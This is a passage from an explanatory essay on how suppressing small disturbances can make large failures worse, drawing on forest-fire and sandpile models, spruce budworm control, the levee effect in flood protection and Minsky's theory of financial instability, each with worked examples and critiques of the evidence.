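For a single row of sites that drains at both ends, they proved which policy is best for every penalty on removing a grain. If the penalty is no greater than that for one toppling, the best policy is to remove a grain whenever the row contains any. At higher penalties, it is best to keep only a central block of sites clear, and the block should narrow as the penalty rises. Once the penalty exceeds about one eighth of the square of the row's length, the best policy is never to intervene.

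In a row of 100 sites, for example, a controller who counts each removal as equivalent to 100 topplings should keep the middle 74 sites clear. Removal is no longer worthwhile if each one counts as more than 1,275 topplings, which is the average size of the cascade that a grain landing in the middle of an uncontrolled row would start. Grains in the middle matter most because they have the farthest to travel before they fall off an end, causing topplings along the way.

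The best policy depends on how the sites are connected. De Jongh and colleagues found that when every site is connected to every other, or when all sites are connected only through a central hub, either always intervening or never intervening is best, whatever intervention costs.

Removal can be worthwhile here even though every toppling does the same damage, whether the cascade is small or large. Under that assumption, changing only the rate of cascades would not have affected the damage. This is a strong argument for draining measures where they are available, because it doesn't depend on large failures being disproportionately damaging.

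### Large failures in well-designed systems

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle proposed that heavy tails can also arise in systems that design or natural selection has shaped to produce as much as possible in the face of a known hazard. These systems do not drift into a critical state.

Their main example is also a forest. Lightning strikes some parts more often than others, and the owner can limit the spread of fire by building fire roads, but each kilometre costs money. A sensible owner divides the parts that lightning often strikes into small blocks and leaves the rest in large ones. Most fires then burn a small block, but occasionally lightning strikes a very large block and it burns. Fire sizes have a heavy tail even though the owner has spent the money well and suppression has not caused fuel to build up.

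Carlson and Doyle's derivation depends on assumptions about the hazard. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critical review of such explanations, points out that they obtain a power law for the size of failures only by assuming other power laws. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that the result may be another heavy-tailed distribution, depending on what the designer optimizes.

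A design of this type is robust against the hazards its designer planned for and very sensitive to others. If a new campsite opened in the part of the forest with few fire roads, campfires could start large fires there far more often than lightning had. Prevention can thus leave a system exposed to large failures even if fragility does not accumulate over time. A heavy tail in the records of a power grid or a forest therefore cannot show whether the system organized itself into a critical state or whether somebody designed it well for a different set of hazards.

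### What the models can show about real forests

The models show that, under simple rules, preventing small events can be enough to make large ones worse. A particular forest may not follow those rules. In all the models above, a tree either burns completely or escapes untouched, so they cannot represent the shift from surface fires to high-severity ones in the Jemez Mountains. A model tree can also burn as soon as it appears, whereas the Yellowstone stands that burned in 1988 had taken centuries to become flammable.

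Yoder, Turcotte and Rundle applied sandpile reasoning to historical fire records in 2011. According to *Sand and fire* (Gang, Jia and Herniter, 2021), they concluded that letting small early-season fires burn out naturally makes a region more resistant to fire, and that aggressively suppressing them can significantly increase the rate of large fires. Their evidence came from natural experiments, where firefighting policy is not assigned at random, so other differences between places or years may also have affected the rate of large fires.

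Gang and colleagues simulated deliberate burning on a grid of 400 boxes by emptying every box with three grains at regular intervals. Doing this once every 800 grains or less often made no difference, but shorter intervals made large cascades rarer. The emptied grains vanished, so this represents a burn that removes fuel perfectly and never escapes. In fire records from three US states, the corresponding effect of prescribed burning was weak or absent.

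The Drossel-Schwabl model also fits fire records poorly. Zinck, Pascual and Grimm (2011), in *Understanding Shifts in Wildfire Regimes as Emergent Threshold Phenomena*, point out that the slope of the size distribution varies from region to region. In the eastern United States, the frequency of fires falls roughly 80-fold for every tenfold increase in size, compared with about 20-fold in the west. The model always organizes itself into the same state, so it produces a fall of about 16-fold everywhere. It therefore generates too many large fires and cannot account for the differences between regions.

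Zinck and his co-authors changed one rule of the model, so that fire spreads to a neighbouring tree only with some probability instead of always. The probability represents the weather, terrain and vegetation of a region. They describe each region by how readily a burning patch ignites new patches relative to how readily it goes out, a ratio borrowed from epidemiology. Below a ratio of 1, fires usually die out while small. Near 1, a slight increase in the ratio makes the average fire much larger. The forest does not move towards a ratio of 1 by itself, so they reject self-organized criticality as an explanation of wildfire.

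With suitable ratios, the model matched the size distributions of fires over 199 hectares in 12 Canadian regions between 1959 and 1999. The estimated ratios ranged from 0.72 on the wet Pacific coast to well above 1 in the far north. The good fit is less impressive because the researchers chose the ratio, the rate of regrowth and the area of a grid cell separately for each region. In the Boreal Plains of western Canada, the average fire grew from 3,278 to 9,066 hectares around 1980, and the estimated ratio rose from 0.96 to 1.00. In the model, such a large increase in average fire size would be unlikely if the ratio had stayed the same, although the probability was as high as 7% for some assumed values.

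The two accounts imply different effects from firefighting. In a forest that organizes itself into a critical state, a change in how fire spreads should have little lasting effect, because the forest will return to its old state. If Zinck and colleagues are right, the effect depends on the region. They expect suppression to work well where the ratio is below 1, because fires there already spread with difficulty. Where the ratio is well above 1, they expect crews to make little difference and fire size to be limited by how much fuel regrows between fires. Burning or clearing that fuel may help, although an intense fire can still cross treated land.

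In their model, fuel can also be plentiful for a long time without causing large fires. While the ratio is below 1, nearly every site carries fuel, so putting out a fire adds little more. The danger comes from anything that helps fire spread, such as a drier climate or more flammable vegetation. If the ratio rises past 1, fires can burn through fuel that had seemed harmless.

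## Pest control and managed ecosystems

An ecosystem that recovers quickly from small disturbances may still be close to collapse. Holling therefore argued in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) that ecologists should treat two properties separately. He named them in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, while ecological resilience is how large a disturbance it can absorb before it shifts to a different state.

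A ball at the bottom of a basin, with a second basin next to it, can illustrate two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how quickly the ball rolls back after a nudge, so it is high when the sides are steep. Ecological resilience is how far the ball can move before it goes over the rim. A small, steep basin therefore has high engineering resilience and low ecological resilience. The basin can also change shape over the years. If its rim wears down, a push that once left the ball inside will carry it over, and eventually the ball will roll out without a push.

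The distinction matters only where an ecosystem has a second stable state. Holling gives the example of dry grassland in eastern and southern Africa. Wild herds used to graze it in intense bursts, which temporarily favored deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses. When ranchers instead keep a steady, moderate number of cattle, more productive grasses that cope badly with drought take over. The land yields more until a drought comes, and then woody shrubs can replace the grass, often permanently.

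### The spruce budworm

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce in eastern North America. It is scarce for decades, then multiplies several hundredfold within a few years and kills trees over huge areas. Ludwig, Jones and Holling (1978), in *Qualitative Analysis of Insect Outbreak Systems*, explained these outbreaks by how much faster budworm numbers change than the trees, which need 7 to 10 years to replace their foliage. They first modelled the budworm population in a forest of fixed size, then let the forest grow.

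If there are B larvae per acre, their number changes at the rate

dB/dt = r_B·B(1 − B/K_B) − β·B²/(α² + B²)

The first term is growth. When larvae are few, they increase at the rate r_B, or about 4.6-fold a year. Growth slows as B approaches K_B, the largest number that the foliage can feed. The second term is the number that birds eat. B is squared because birds mostly ignore larvae when they are scarce but learn to search for them once they are common. The term levels off at β, about 43,200 larvae per acre per year, because each bird can eat only so much and territorial behaviour limits the number of birds. Birds eat half that amount when the density of larvae is α.

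K_B, the larvae's carrying capacity, and α, the number of larvae at which predation reaches half its maximum, both depend on the forest's branch area. Doubling the branch area doubles K_B because it feeds twice as many larvae, and doubles α because the birds have twice as many branches to search. The maximum predation rate, β, stays the same. The birds can therefore easily keep up with the larvae in a young stand, but in an older stand with more branches, even a few larvae per branch can add up to more than the birds can eat.

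The table shows the densities at which growth and predation balance, calculated from the equation with the field estimates of Ludwig and colleagues.

| Branch area, as share of maximum | Low stable density (larvae per branch) | Tipping point (larvae per branch) | Outbreak density (larvae per branch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 5.4 | 330 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 2.3 | 332 |
| 60% | none | none | 333 |

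Birds bring the larvae back to the low density when their numbers are below the tipping point. Above it, the larvae increase until food runs short. As the stand grows, the low density and the tipping point move closer together until they meet and disappear at about half the maximum branch area. After that, birds can only slow the increase.

The change is hard to reverse. According to the equation, birds regain control of the larvae only when branch area has fallen to a little over 1% of its maximum. The trees usually die first, because larvae at outbreak density drain their energy nearly three times as fast as the trees can withstand. A new stand then starts with little foliage and the birds in control.

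The model's outbreak cycle lasts about 43 years, and its behaviour resembles that of a much more detailed simulation of the same forest. But Ludwig and colleagues took many of their estimates from that simulation, so the agreement is a weak test of the model.

### Spraying and the "perpetual outbreak"

In the 1950s and 1960s, foresters in eastern Canada sprayed insecticide from aircraft to control the budworm. Using a model, Ludwig and colleagues estimated that a stand survives if spraying keeps the larvae below about 118 per branch, roughly a third of the outbreak density. The stand then settles at half or more of its maximum branch area, where birds can no longer control the larvae. Spraying therefore keeps the trees alive in a state that lets the larvae multiply again as soon as it stops. Ludwig and colleagues connect this result to a "perpetual outbreak" that followed spraying in New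 Brunswick.

Foliage makes the forest more vulnerable as it builds up, much as fuel does in dry pine forests, and spraying blocks the outbreaks that would have killed the mature trees and removed the conditions for another outbreak for decades. Holling also says that spraying left larger areas of forest in the same partly eaten state, and that pulp mills expanded because the wood seemed safe. In the early 1970s he thought that tree deaths in the next outbreak could be more intense and widespread than in any before it.

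The major crisis that Holling describes in New Brunswick was a projected wood shortage. In the late 1970s, a forest inventory showed that there would not be enough wood for the existing mills, because past harvests had reduced the supply and years of moderate defoliation had weakened the mature stands. Spraying had also become more expensive as oil prices rose and the public objected to the pesticides. The province then passed a law that changed how it licensed and managed its forests. This history supports Holling's point that the industry came to depend on spraying, but it does not show that spraying caused an unprecedented outbreak.

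The areas affected are also weak evidence that spraying made later outbreaks worse. According to *A model of an Outbreak*, a set of course notes, the outbreaks of about 1910, 1940 and 1970 defoliated 10, 25 and 55 million hectares. The first increase came before the spraying, so something else must have caused it. New Brunswick covers only about 7 million hectares, so most of the 1970 outbreak took place elsewhere. Even if spraying made the later damage worse, a full account would have to subtract the value of the trees it kept alive for decades.

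### Natural enemies and early treatment

According to the same notes, this kind of model leaves out parasites and disease. Ludwig and colleagues did consider parasites but assumed that they multiply too slowly to check an outbreak. The Canadian entomologist Tomo Royama disagreed, arguing in 1984 that budworm numbers rise and fall in a long, continuous cycle driven mainly by natural enemies such as parasites and disease.

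If Royama is right, an outbreak ends when the insect's natural enemies catch up, even if plenty of foliage remains, so keeping trees alive would not by itself prolong it. The two accounts also differ about the decades between outbreaks. Larval density should stay low and stable for years if birds control it, but should always be rising or falling if it follows a cycle. Long records from those decades are therefore more useful for settling the dispute than records of outbreaks.

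Since 2014, a programme in Atlantic Canada has tried to prevent outbreaks by finding and spraying hot spots where larvae are still few but increasing, instead of waiting to protect foliage later. In the model of Ludwig and colleagues, this can work in a stand that is not yet mature. At 40% of the maximum branch area, reducing the larvae from 4 to 2 per branch takes them below the tipping point, and birds then reduce them further. A mature stand has no tipping point, so the larvae increase again and crews have to repeat the spraying.

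The programme's researchers reported in 2019 that, after five years, larvae were much scarcer in northern New Brunswick than in neighbouring Quebec. However, Quebec's outbreak had started earlier, and five years is short compared with the 30 to 40 years between outbreaks. Early treatment also leaves the foliage in place, so if Holling's account is right, it may only postpone an outbreak unless harvesting or natural tree deaths reduce the area of mature forest in the meantime.

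### The pathology of natural resource management

Holling and Meffe (1996) generalized from cases like the budworm to what they call the pathology of natural resource management. An agency chooses one variable, such as the number of insects, and holds it steady. Early success reduces the ecosystem's natural variation and leaves it less able to absorb a shock. The agency concentrates on efficiency and attends less to the wider system, while industries invest as if the control will last. When problems appear, the agency responds with more of the same control, which increases dependence on it. Holling and Meffe recommend that managers preserve critical types and ranges of natural variation.

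Salmon hatcheries on the west coast of North America followed this pattern, according to Holling. The hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, so people invested more in fishing and fished harder. The extra fishing drove less productive wild stocks to local extinction. The industry came to rely on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity then began to decline as ocean conditions changed.

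Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, compared Holling and Meffe's account with two other influential critiques of central management and found that the theory had never been stated consistently. Holling and Meffe emphasize the loss of variation. The other two critiques also emphasize that uniform rules fit local conditions badly, which can do damage immediately, without anything building up. A failed policy alone therefore does not confirm the pathology. Cox also considers some elements of the pathology, such as central authority, unavoidable or even desirable in some circumstances.

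Holling looked for a counterexample and found one in warm-blooded animals, which have flourished even though they control their body temperature tightly. Using published data, he estimated that cold-blooded land animals can survive a range of internal temperatures about 40°C wide, compared with 30°C for cold-blooded water animals and 20°C for birds and mammals. Tight control goes with a narrower safe range, though the comparison cannot show which came first. Holling attributes the success of birds and mammals partly to their five overlapping ways of regulating temperature, none of them especially efficient, and partly to living near the limit, where errors show up immediately. By contrast, the agencies he criticizes relied on one rigid method and had cut themselves off from early signs of error.

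### Steadier yields and a smaller safe range

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) uses three models to test the idea in its title. In each, a manager tries to reduce fluctuations over a few years, and the researchers record how much pressure the ecosystem can take before it shifts to a worse state.

The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus feeds algae. The water is reliably clear while the yearly input stays below 1.47 grams per square metre, and reliably murky above 1.84. In the model, a sewage plant operator makes small changes to the plant's discharge to offset recent shocks. These changes reduce fluctuations that last less than about six years but increase slower ones, and the lake turns murky at a lower phosphorus input than it would without them.

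In the second model, a fishery manager keeps the catch steady from year to year, and the fish stock collapses at a lower harvesting pressure, partly because this policy slightly raises the average catch. The extra catch does not fully explain the result, because the stock still collapses at a lower pressure in another version where the manager smooths only the environmental shocks. The third model is a dry grassland like Holling's example. When a rancher clears woody plants in a way that steadies the grass over the short term, shrubs displace all the grass at a cattle density that the grass could otherwise have survived.

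Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because a run of bad years can last long enough to push an ecosystem across a threshold. In linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes, reducing variation on one timescale necessarily increases it on another, a result known as Bode's law. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no equally complete theory exists for ecosystems with thresholds, so their conclusion rests on simulations.

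In the grassland model, a manager who reduced the slow fluctuations and accepted larger yearly ones kept grass plentiful at every cattle density tested, so these simulations do not show that all stability is harmful. This approach is difficult because ranchers, officials and voters tend to notice the yearly fluctuations.

### Warning signs before a threshold

Smoothing out fluctuations can also hide signs that an ecosystem is nearing a threshold. As it gets closer, the ecosystem recovers more slowly from each disturbance, which makes each year's measurement more like the last and the fluctuations larger. Ecologists call these changes early-warning signals. Carpenter and colleagues warn that a manager who suppresses short-term fluctuations can cancel out these signals.

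Even without such a manager, the signals may come late. In the budworm equation, a small surplus of larvae shrinks by about two thirds in 9 months when the stand has 20% of its maximum branch area, and in 13 months at 40%. At 50%, just before the threshold, the same decline takes about five years. Most of the slowing occurs while the stand grows from 40% to 50%, which takes about four years at the estimated growth rate, so a forester who counts larvae once a year would have about four counts in which to notice it.

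*No warning for slow transitions* varied how fast the system responds in four other models with thresholds and found that slow systems can change state without a usable warning. A single large shock can also push an ecosystem into a different state while it still recovers quickly from small ones. False alarms can occur when, for example, several years of unusually variable weather make a population fluctuate more even though it is nowhere near a threshold. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues tested early-warning signals on plankton records from lakes around the world and found that most of the signals did no better than chance.

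If the budworm model is right, foresters can detect the risk of an outbreak much earlier by measuring foliage than by counting insects. A stand takes about 23 years to grow from 10% to 50% of its maximum branch area, and foresters can measure that growth throughout.

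## Levees and building on floodplains

White (1945), a geographer, estimated in *Human Adjustment to Floods* that floods in the United States killed about 83 people and destroyed more than $75 million of property a year. He argued that "flood losses are largely acts of man", because a flood does little damage where nobody has built. Federal agencies mostly responded to floods with levees, reservoirs and wider channels. Taxpayers across the country paid for much of this work while floodplain landowners gained from it, which White thought encouraged people to keep building where rivers flood.

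Later researchers named the problem the levee effect, or the safe development paradox. Flood protection encourages building on the protected land, so a flood that exceeds the protection does more damage. A levee stops the small floods that used to reach a town every few years, so residents' memories of flooding fade, and newcomers have none. The land becomes more valuable, so its owners build on it. Residents stop raising their floors or keeping valuables upstairs, much as drivers may take more risks in a safer car. Eventually the river rises higher than the levee was designed for and floods far more property than it would have before the levee was built.

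Private precautions can greatly reduce flood losses. White describes two shopkeepers in a town on the Ohio River whose stores were at the same height and did about the same trade. When forecasters predicted a flood in 1936, one moved all his goods to higher ground within six hours, which cost him $200 plus redecorating. The other stacked his goods just above the predicted water level. The river rose several feet higher, and he lost $3,000 of stock. A levee fails in a similar way, because it gives full protection up to a certain height and almost none above it.

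White is often credited with discovering the levee effect, but he found only "meager evidence" that reservoirs and channel works draw people onto floodplains. He also thought that levees apparently caused no major changes in how cities used their land.

### A worked example

Suppose a river floods a town in one year in 20 on average, and each flood costs 10. The expected loss is 0.5 a year. A levee then cuts the yearly chance of flooding to 1 in 200.

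| Situation | Yearly chance of flooding | Cost of one flood | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Levee, same property | 1 in 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Levee, three times the property | 1 in 200 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Levee, ten times the property | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

Large floods do more damage as soon as the town starts to grow, but the expected loss does not return to its old level of 0.5 until property has grown tenfold, which would take about 78 years at 3% a year. By then a single flood costs 100.

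Even this comparison understates the levee's benefit if the town would have grown anyway. If property would have tripled without a levee, the unprotected town would lose 1.5 a year, three times as much as the protected town with ten times its original property. The benefit shrinks if households stop taking precautions. If those precautions used to prevent 30% of the damage, the same flood now costs about 14 instead of 10, and sevenfold growth is enough to bring the expected loss back to 0.5.

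Over 50 years, the unprotected town has a 92% chance of at least one flood and the protected town a 22% chance. Most towns with such a levee will therefore consider it a complete success after 50 years, no matter how much they have built behind it.

The example treats all floods as equally deep, but a flood that overtops a levee is deeper than the ones the levee stopped. Levees can also raise the river by cutting it off from land where it used to spread. White reports that levee districts along the Illinois and Yazoo rivers, each building to protect its own land, raised flood crests by several feet.

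### Models of memory, settlement and dikes

In 2013 the hydrologist Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues turned this account into a mathematical model in socio-hydrology, the study of how people and rivers affect each other. In the model, a flood destroys part of a settlement and adds to residents' memory of flooding, which then fades by a fixed percentage each year. People settle farther from the river while the memory is strong and move back as it fades, because land near the water is more profitable. After a flood the community may also raise its levees, which stop smaller floods but make the water higher when it does get through.

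The rate of forgetting matters because levees lengthen the time between floods. If memory fades by 5% a year, about 36% of it remains after 20 years and almost none after 200. A community without levees therefore suffers frequent small losses and stays away from the river, while one that relies on levees builds close to the water between floods and then suffers a disaster. The model shows how a few plausible rules can produce the levee effect, but the researchers chose those rules with the effect in mind, so it is not evidence that real towns follow them.

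Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020), in *The safe development paradox*, estimated the size of the effect in the European Union using an agent-based model, which simulates the separate decisions of many households and governments. They ran it to 2050. Each regional government compares the cost of a higher dike with the damage it would prevent. Reactive governments do this only after a flood, and proactive ones every six years. Households decide whether to flood-proof an existing building or elevate a new one. Just after a flood, they overestimate the chance of another by a factor of ten. By the second year without a flood they underestimate it, and eventually they treat it as a tenth of its true value.

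The model also requires an estimate of how many people move in behind a new dike. Haer and colleagues took this from a study of Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000, which compared population growth in places that received better protection with growth in places that did not. In the 15 years after protection improved, the protected places grew faster by up to about one percentage point a year. Haer and colleagues know of no other study that has measured how population growth responds to both floods and new protection.

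In the model, proactive governments more than halved the expected yearly damage to homes in 2050, from about €10 billion to €4.5 billion. But a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 did 8.6% more damage on average than under reactive governments, and at least 30% more in a few regions. The results therefore support the claim that protection makes large floods more damaging, but contradict the claim that it raises total damage.

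Haer and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to lapsed precautions, because the share of residential buildings that owners had flood-proofed or raised fell from 39% to 36%. Their totals suggest a more even split between lapsed precautions and people moving in behind the dikes. Proactive policy added about €53 billion to the damage from 1-in-500-year floods across the EU, assuming every region flooded at once. Without the extra people behind the dikes, it would have added roughly €27 billion.

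Flood-proofing is a draining measure because it reduces the damage a flood can do once it gets past the dike. When households in the model judged the risk correctly, as they might if insurers offered discounts for flood-proofed homes, the damage from 1-in-500-year floods was €96 billion lower than under reactive governments, even with the higher dikes. Requiring owners to elevate new buildings also removed most of the levee effect. The results are less certain outside the Netherlands because people elsewhere may respond to dikes differently, but doubling the population response in three test countries raised the damage by only about 6%.

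### What the case studies measure

Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies published between 2001 and November 2025. They judge that about 70% provided conclusive evidence of the levee effect or the wider safe development paradox, while 5% found that it was absent or had been counteracted. The 70% is a share of studies and can't be read as the share of levees that have the effect, because researchers tend to study places where they already suspect it, and a search for papers that mention the levee effect can miss those that found ordinary growth behind a levee and never used the term.

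The studies also measure different steps of the process. Some use maps, satellite images or census data to see whether buildings and people have multiplied behind a levee. Others survey residents about whether they feel safe and what precautions they take. Evidence is scarcer for the last step, in which rare floods do more damage in protected areas. Only nine of 40 case studies published by the end of 2023 found this.

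Fusinato and colleagues found that 43% of the 56 studies looked only at exposure, and that this share was higher among the most recent ones. They argue that more houses behind a levee cannot confirm the effect, because the people in them may be well prepared. A town with a stable population may still become more vulnerable if its residents stop preparing.

Counting houses also does not show whether people would have built them anyway. In 2015 Domeneghetti and colleagues found that towns had spread across the protected floodplain of the Po in Italy, but they could not establish that the levees caused the spread. The Dutch population study is better on this point because it compares protected municipalities with others over the same years. But the Dutch government may have strengthened dikes first where it expected growth.

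The Jamuna River in Bangladesh has had a levee along its west bank since the 1960s, which the authorities maintain well only in some places, and has none along its east bank. Ferdous and colleagues (2020) compared two urban and five rural areas along the river. Population density had risen most where protection was best, and in the 2017 floods death rates were lower in the less protected areas. All seven areas share the same river and much the same climate, which rules out some other explanations. But seven areas is a small sample, and population growth may again have led to better upkeep, rather than the reverse.

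Protection does not always make people complacent. In Brisbane, Australia, Starominski-Uehara (2021) found that people living downstream of a dam did not feel safe and kept taking precautions because they had been through earlier disasters. This suggests that complacency will be weaker where people remember a recent failure of the protection.

### New Orleans before Katrina

In 1945 White cited New Orleans as an example of wise adjustment to floods, because its people could carry on business while the river stood high above their streets. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the city.

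The protection that failed in 2005 dated largely from a federal project that Congress approved after Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in 1965. According to a 2006 analysis by the planning scholar Raymond Burby, 79% of the benefits used to justify the project were to come from new development it would make possible, and only 21% from protecting existing buildings. Much of the new housing went up on low ground that flooded badly in 2005.

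Burby's account shows that officials intended people to build behind the levees, but it cannot show how much worse this made the disaster. Ishiwatari, Fukuwatari and Kawasaki (2026), in *Short-term optimization, long-term vulnerability*, point out that it was mainly a qualitative study of institutions and did not add up the economic effects of each decision. The city of New Orleans had also been losing residents since the 1960s while its suburbs grew, so some of the new housing was for people moving within the region.

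Several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the height they were built to withstand. Better engineering would therefore have prevented some of the flooding, no matter how many houses stood behind the walls. *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (2017) warns that seepage and unstable slopes probably make the city's present levees more likely to fail than a comparison of water level and levee height would suggest. Since Katrina, Louisiana has aimed to limit the yearly chance of flooding to 1 in 100 for most projects, and has suggested 1 in 500 for critical buildings such as hospitals.

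### A narrowed river in Japan

In 1924 engineers completed the Okozu channel on the Shinano River, Japan's longest. The channel diverts floodwater to the sea before it reaches the city of Niigata. Because the flood risk was lower, the city reclaimed part of the riverbed for building in the 1930s and 1940s. This helped Niigata to develop, but the narrower river could carry less water in a flood. The government then had to build a second diversion, the Sekiya channel, which opened in 1972.

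Ishiwatari and colleagues reconstructed the costs and benefits of all three projects from historical records. The reclamation looked profitable when they evaluated it alone, because the accounts left out the flood capacity the river had lost. They put the cost of replacing that capacity at 365 billion yen, or about $2.4 billion. They estimated a net loss of up to 12 trillion yen, or $80 billion, for the three projects together.

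The upper figure is an uncertain maximum that depends on what would have happened to Niigata without the projects. The calculation uses an interest rate of 4% a year, at which a sum from 1935 grows 23-fold by 2015, so a modest change in the rate could alter the total considerably. The sequence of events is better established than their cost. Ishiwatari and colleagues attribute these events to a mismatch in timing, since officials plan for years or decades while the largest floods may be centuries apart.

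### Building just outside the flood map

A line on a map may have an effect similar to a levee's. In the United States, federal flood maps mark the land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year, known as the 100-year floodplain. Owners inside the line may have to buy flood insurance and meet stricter building rules, while those just outside it usually avoid both, although their risk is only slightly lower.

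Georgina Sanchez and colleagues used floodplain maps from more than 2,300 counties to study where Americans build in relation to this line. NC State's *How We Classify Flood Risk May Give Developers, Home Buyers a False Sense of Security* reports that 24% of the country's developed land in 2019 lay within 250 metres of the floodplain's edge. In the researchers' simulations, about 22% of new development between 2020 and 2060, or roughly 6,900 square kilometres, falls in the same strip.

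Sanchez and colleagues suggest that the maps encourage building in the strip by making it seem safe. The pattern is consistent with this, but towns grew up beside rivers long before the government mapped floodplains. In steep country the only flat land is often next to a stream, as Sanchez says of western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene caused severe flooding in 2024. To tell how much of the building is due to the maps rather than the rivers, researchers would need to compare building in the same places before and after officials drew the floodplain boundary.

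### Development as a benefit

Many economists would object that levees are built partly to allow growth behind them. Floodplains have fertile soil, flat land and easy access to water transport, and a country that left them empty would give up much income. White himself counted more productive use of the land as a proper benefit of flood protection. Haer and colleagues also accept that the gains from building in a risky area may exceed the losses.

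In the worked example, tenfold growth puts an extra 90 units of property at risk and adds 0.45 to the expected yearly loss. If that property earns 1% a year more than it would on the best available dry site, the gain is 0.9 a year, twice the added loss. The growth then leaves the town better off, even though its worst flood costs ten times as much.

The gain from building on a protected floodplain has to be measured against building on a dry site instead. A factory that moves from a safe town to a protected floodplain may raise land prices there while adding little to national income. White criticized estimates based on land prices because they count the landowner's profit without measuring the country's gain.

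The economists' argument also assumes that people who build behind a levee know the risk and bear its cost. If they expect the government to compensate them, they will build more than is worthwhile, just as a bank may take more risk when it expects a rescue. If the harm from a flood rises faster than the size of the flood, the expected loss in the example is too low.

### Raising the dikes in the Netherlands

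The Dutch have kept building behind their dikes and have raised the dikes' safety standards as there was more to protect. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in 1953, a government commission weighed the cost of stronger dikes against the value of what they protected. Its standard for the most populous part of the coast required sea defences to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given year.

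In 2008 a second commission recommended making protection ten times stricter, partly because many more people and much more property now lay behind the dikes. The standards that took effect in 2017 vary by stretch of dike, from a 1 in 300 chance of flooding each year to a 1 in 100,000 chance, and are strictest where a flood would do the most harm.

If the town in the worked example followed this policy after growing tenfold, it would raise its levee until the yearly chance of flooding was 1 in 2,000. Its expected loss would fall back to 0.05 a year, but a flood would still cause a loss of 100. The policy can keep total damage low as long as the country maintains the dikes, but the damage a single flood could cause continues to grow.

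Besides raising dikes, the Dutch have given their rivers more room. In 1995 high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes, although the main dikes held. The government later moved some dikes back and lowered parts of the floodplain, the reverse of what Niigata had done. Haer and colleagues note that few Dutch households behind the dikes take their own precautions, whereas people who live on the river side often have raised houses.

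## Calm markets and the growth of debt

During calm years, banks and companies can become fragile by accumulating debt, much as a town behind a levee does by adding houses. The American economist Hyman Minsky built a theory of financial crises on this idea, which he set out at length in his 1986 book *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* and summarized in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992). He argued that prosperity leads people to borrow in ways that make the economy unstable, so a crisis can occur without an outside shock such as a war.

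### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky classified borrowers by how much of their debt payments their income can cover. Suppose three companies each owe 100. This year each must pay 5 in interest and repay 10 of the loan.

| Type of finance | Income | New borrowing needed | Debt at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| Speculative | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Ponzi | 3 | 12 | 102 |

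The hedge borrower covers both interest and principal from its income. The speculative borrower covers the interest but has to take out a new loan to repay the old one. The Ponzi borrower cannot pay all the interest, so it must sell assets or let its debt grow. The name comes from Charles Ponzi, a swindler who paid his early investors with money from later ones, but Ponzi finance in Minsky's sense can be honest, as when a developer earns nothing until a building is finished and sold.

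If the interest rate on the three companies' debts rises from 5% to 8%, the hedge borrower owes 18 and can still pay it all. The speculative borrower owes 8 in interest but has an income of only 5, so it becomes a Ponzi borrower. Minsky expected this to happen on a large scale when the authorities tighten monetary policy to fight inflation in an economy full of speculative borrowers. Borrowers who run short of cash then have to sell assets, and if many sell at once, prices collapse.

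### Why good years lead to riskier borrowing

According to Minsky, an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to settle down after a disturbance, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify it. He argued that a long period of prosperity turns the stable kind of economy into the unstable kind.

Suppose the hedge borrower in the table takes out a second loan of 100 on the same terms and buys a building that earns 6 a year. The building earns 1 more than the interest on the new loan, so the purchase looks profitable. But the borrower now has an income of 26 and payments of 30, so it depends on borrowing again. In a good year borrowing is easy, and a rival that refuses to take the same risk earns less.

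Lenders could prevent this by refusing the second loan. Minsky describes a negotiation in which the businessman is enthusiastic about the profit forecasts and the banker is skeptical. But after ten years in which nearly everyone has repaid, the banker has few recent failures to justify that skepticism. Bankers also make money by lending, so they keep devising new kinds of loan.

Repayment records from a boom are also misleading because new borrowing helps create the profits that repay earlier loans. In Minsky's simplest model, total profits equal total investment, because what one company spends on buildings and machines is income for others. Risky loans therefore look sound as long as investment continues. When investment falls, many borrowers lose income together. Minsky thought that government deficits and rescues had made such collapses in profits less severe than in the 1930s, but that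 they might also have increased inflation.

The 1992 paper states these propositions without proving them. It also doesn't specify how many good years the change takes or how much speculative debt an economy can carry, so the theory is hard to test.

### How risk limits turn calm into leverage

Banks can take on more debt in calm times even if nobody becomes more optimistic, because many of them base their risk limits on recent price movements. A common measure is Value-at-Risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. When prices have moved little, Value-at-Risk is small, so a bank can hold more assets with the same capital.

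Suppose a bank has capital of 10 and must hold capital equal to five times the volatility of its assets (the typical size of their price movements). The table shows the effect of a fall in volatility from 2% to 1%.

| | Volatility of 2% | Volatility of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required for each 100 of assets | 10 | 5 |
| Assets the bank can hold | 100 | 200 |
| Leverage (assets divided by capital) | 10 | 20 |
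| Capital left after a 5% fall in prices | 5 | 0 |
| Assets the bank must sell after a 1% fall in prices | 9 | 38 |

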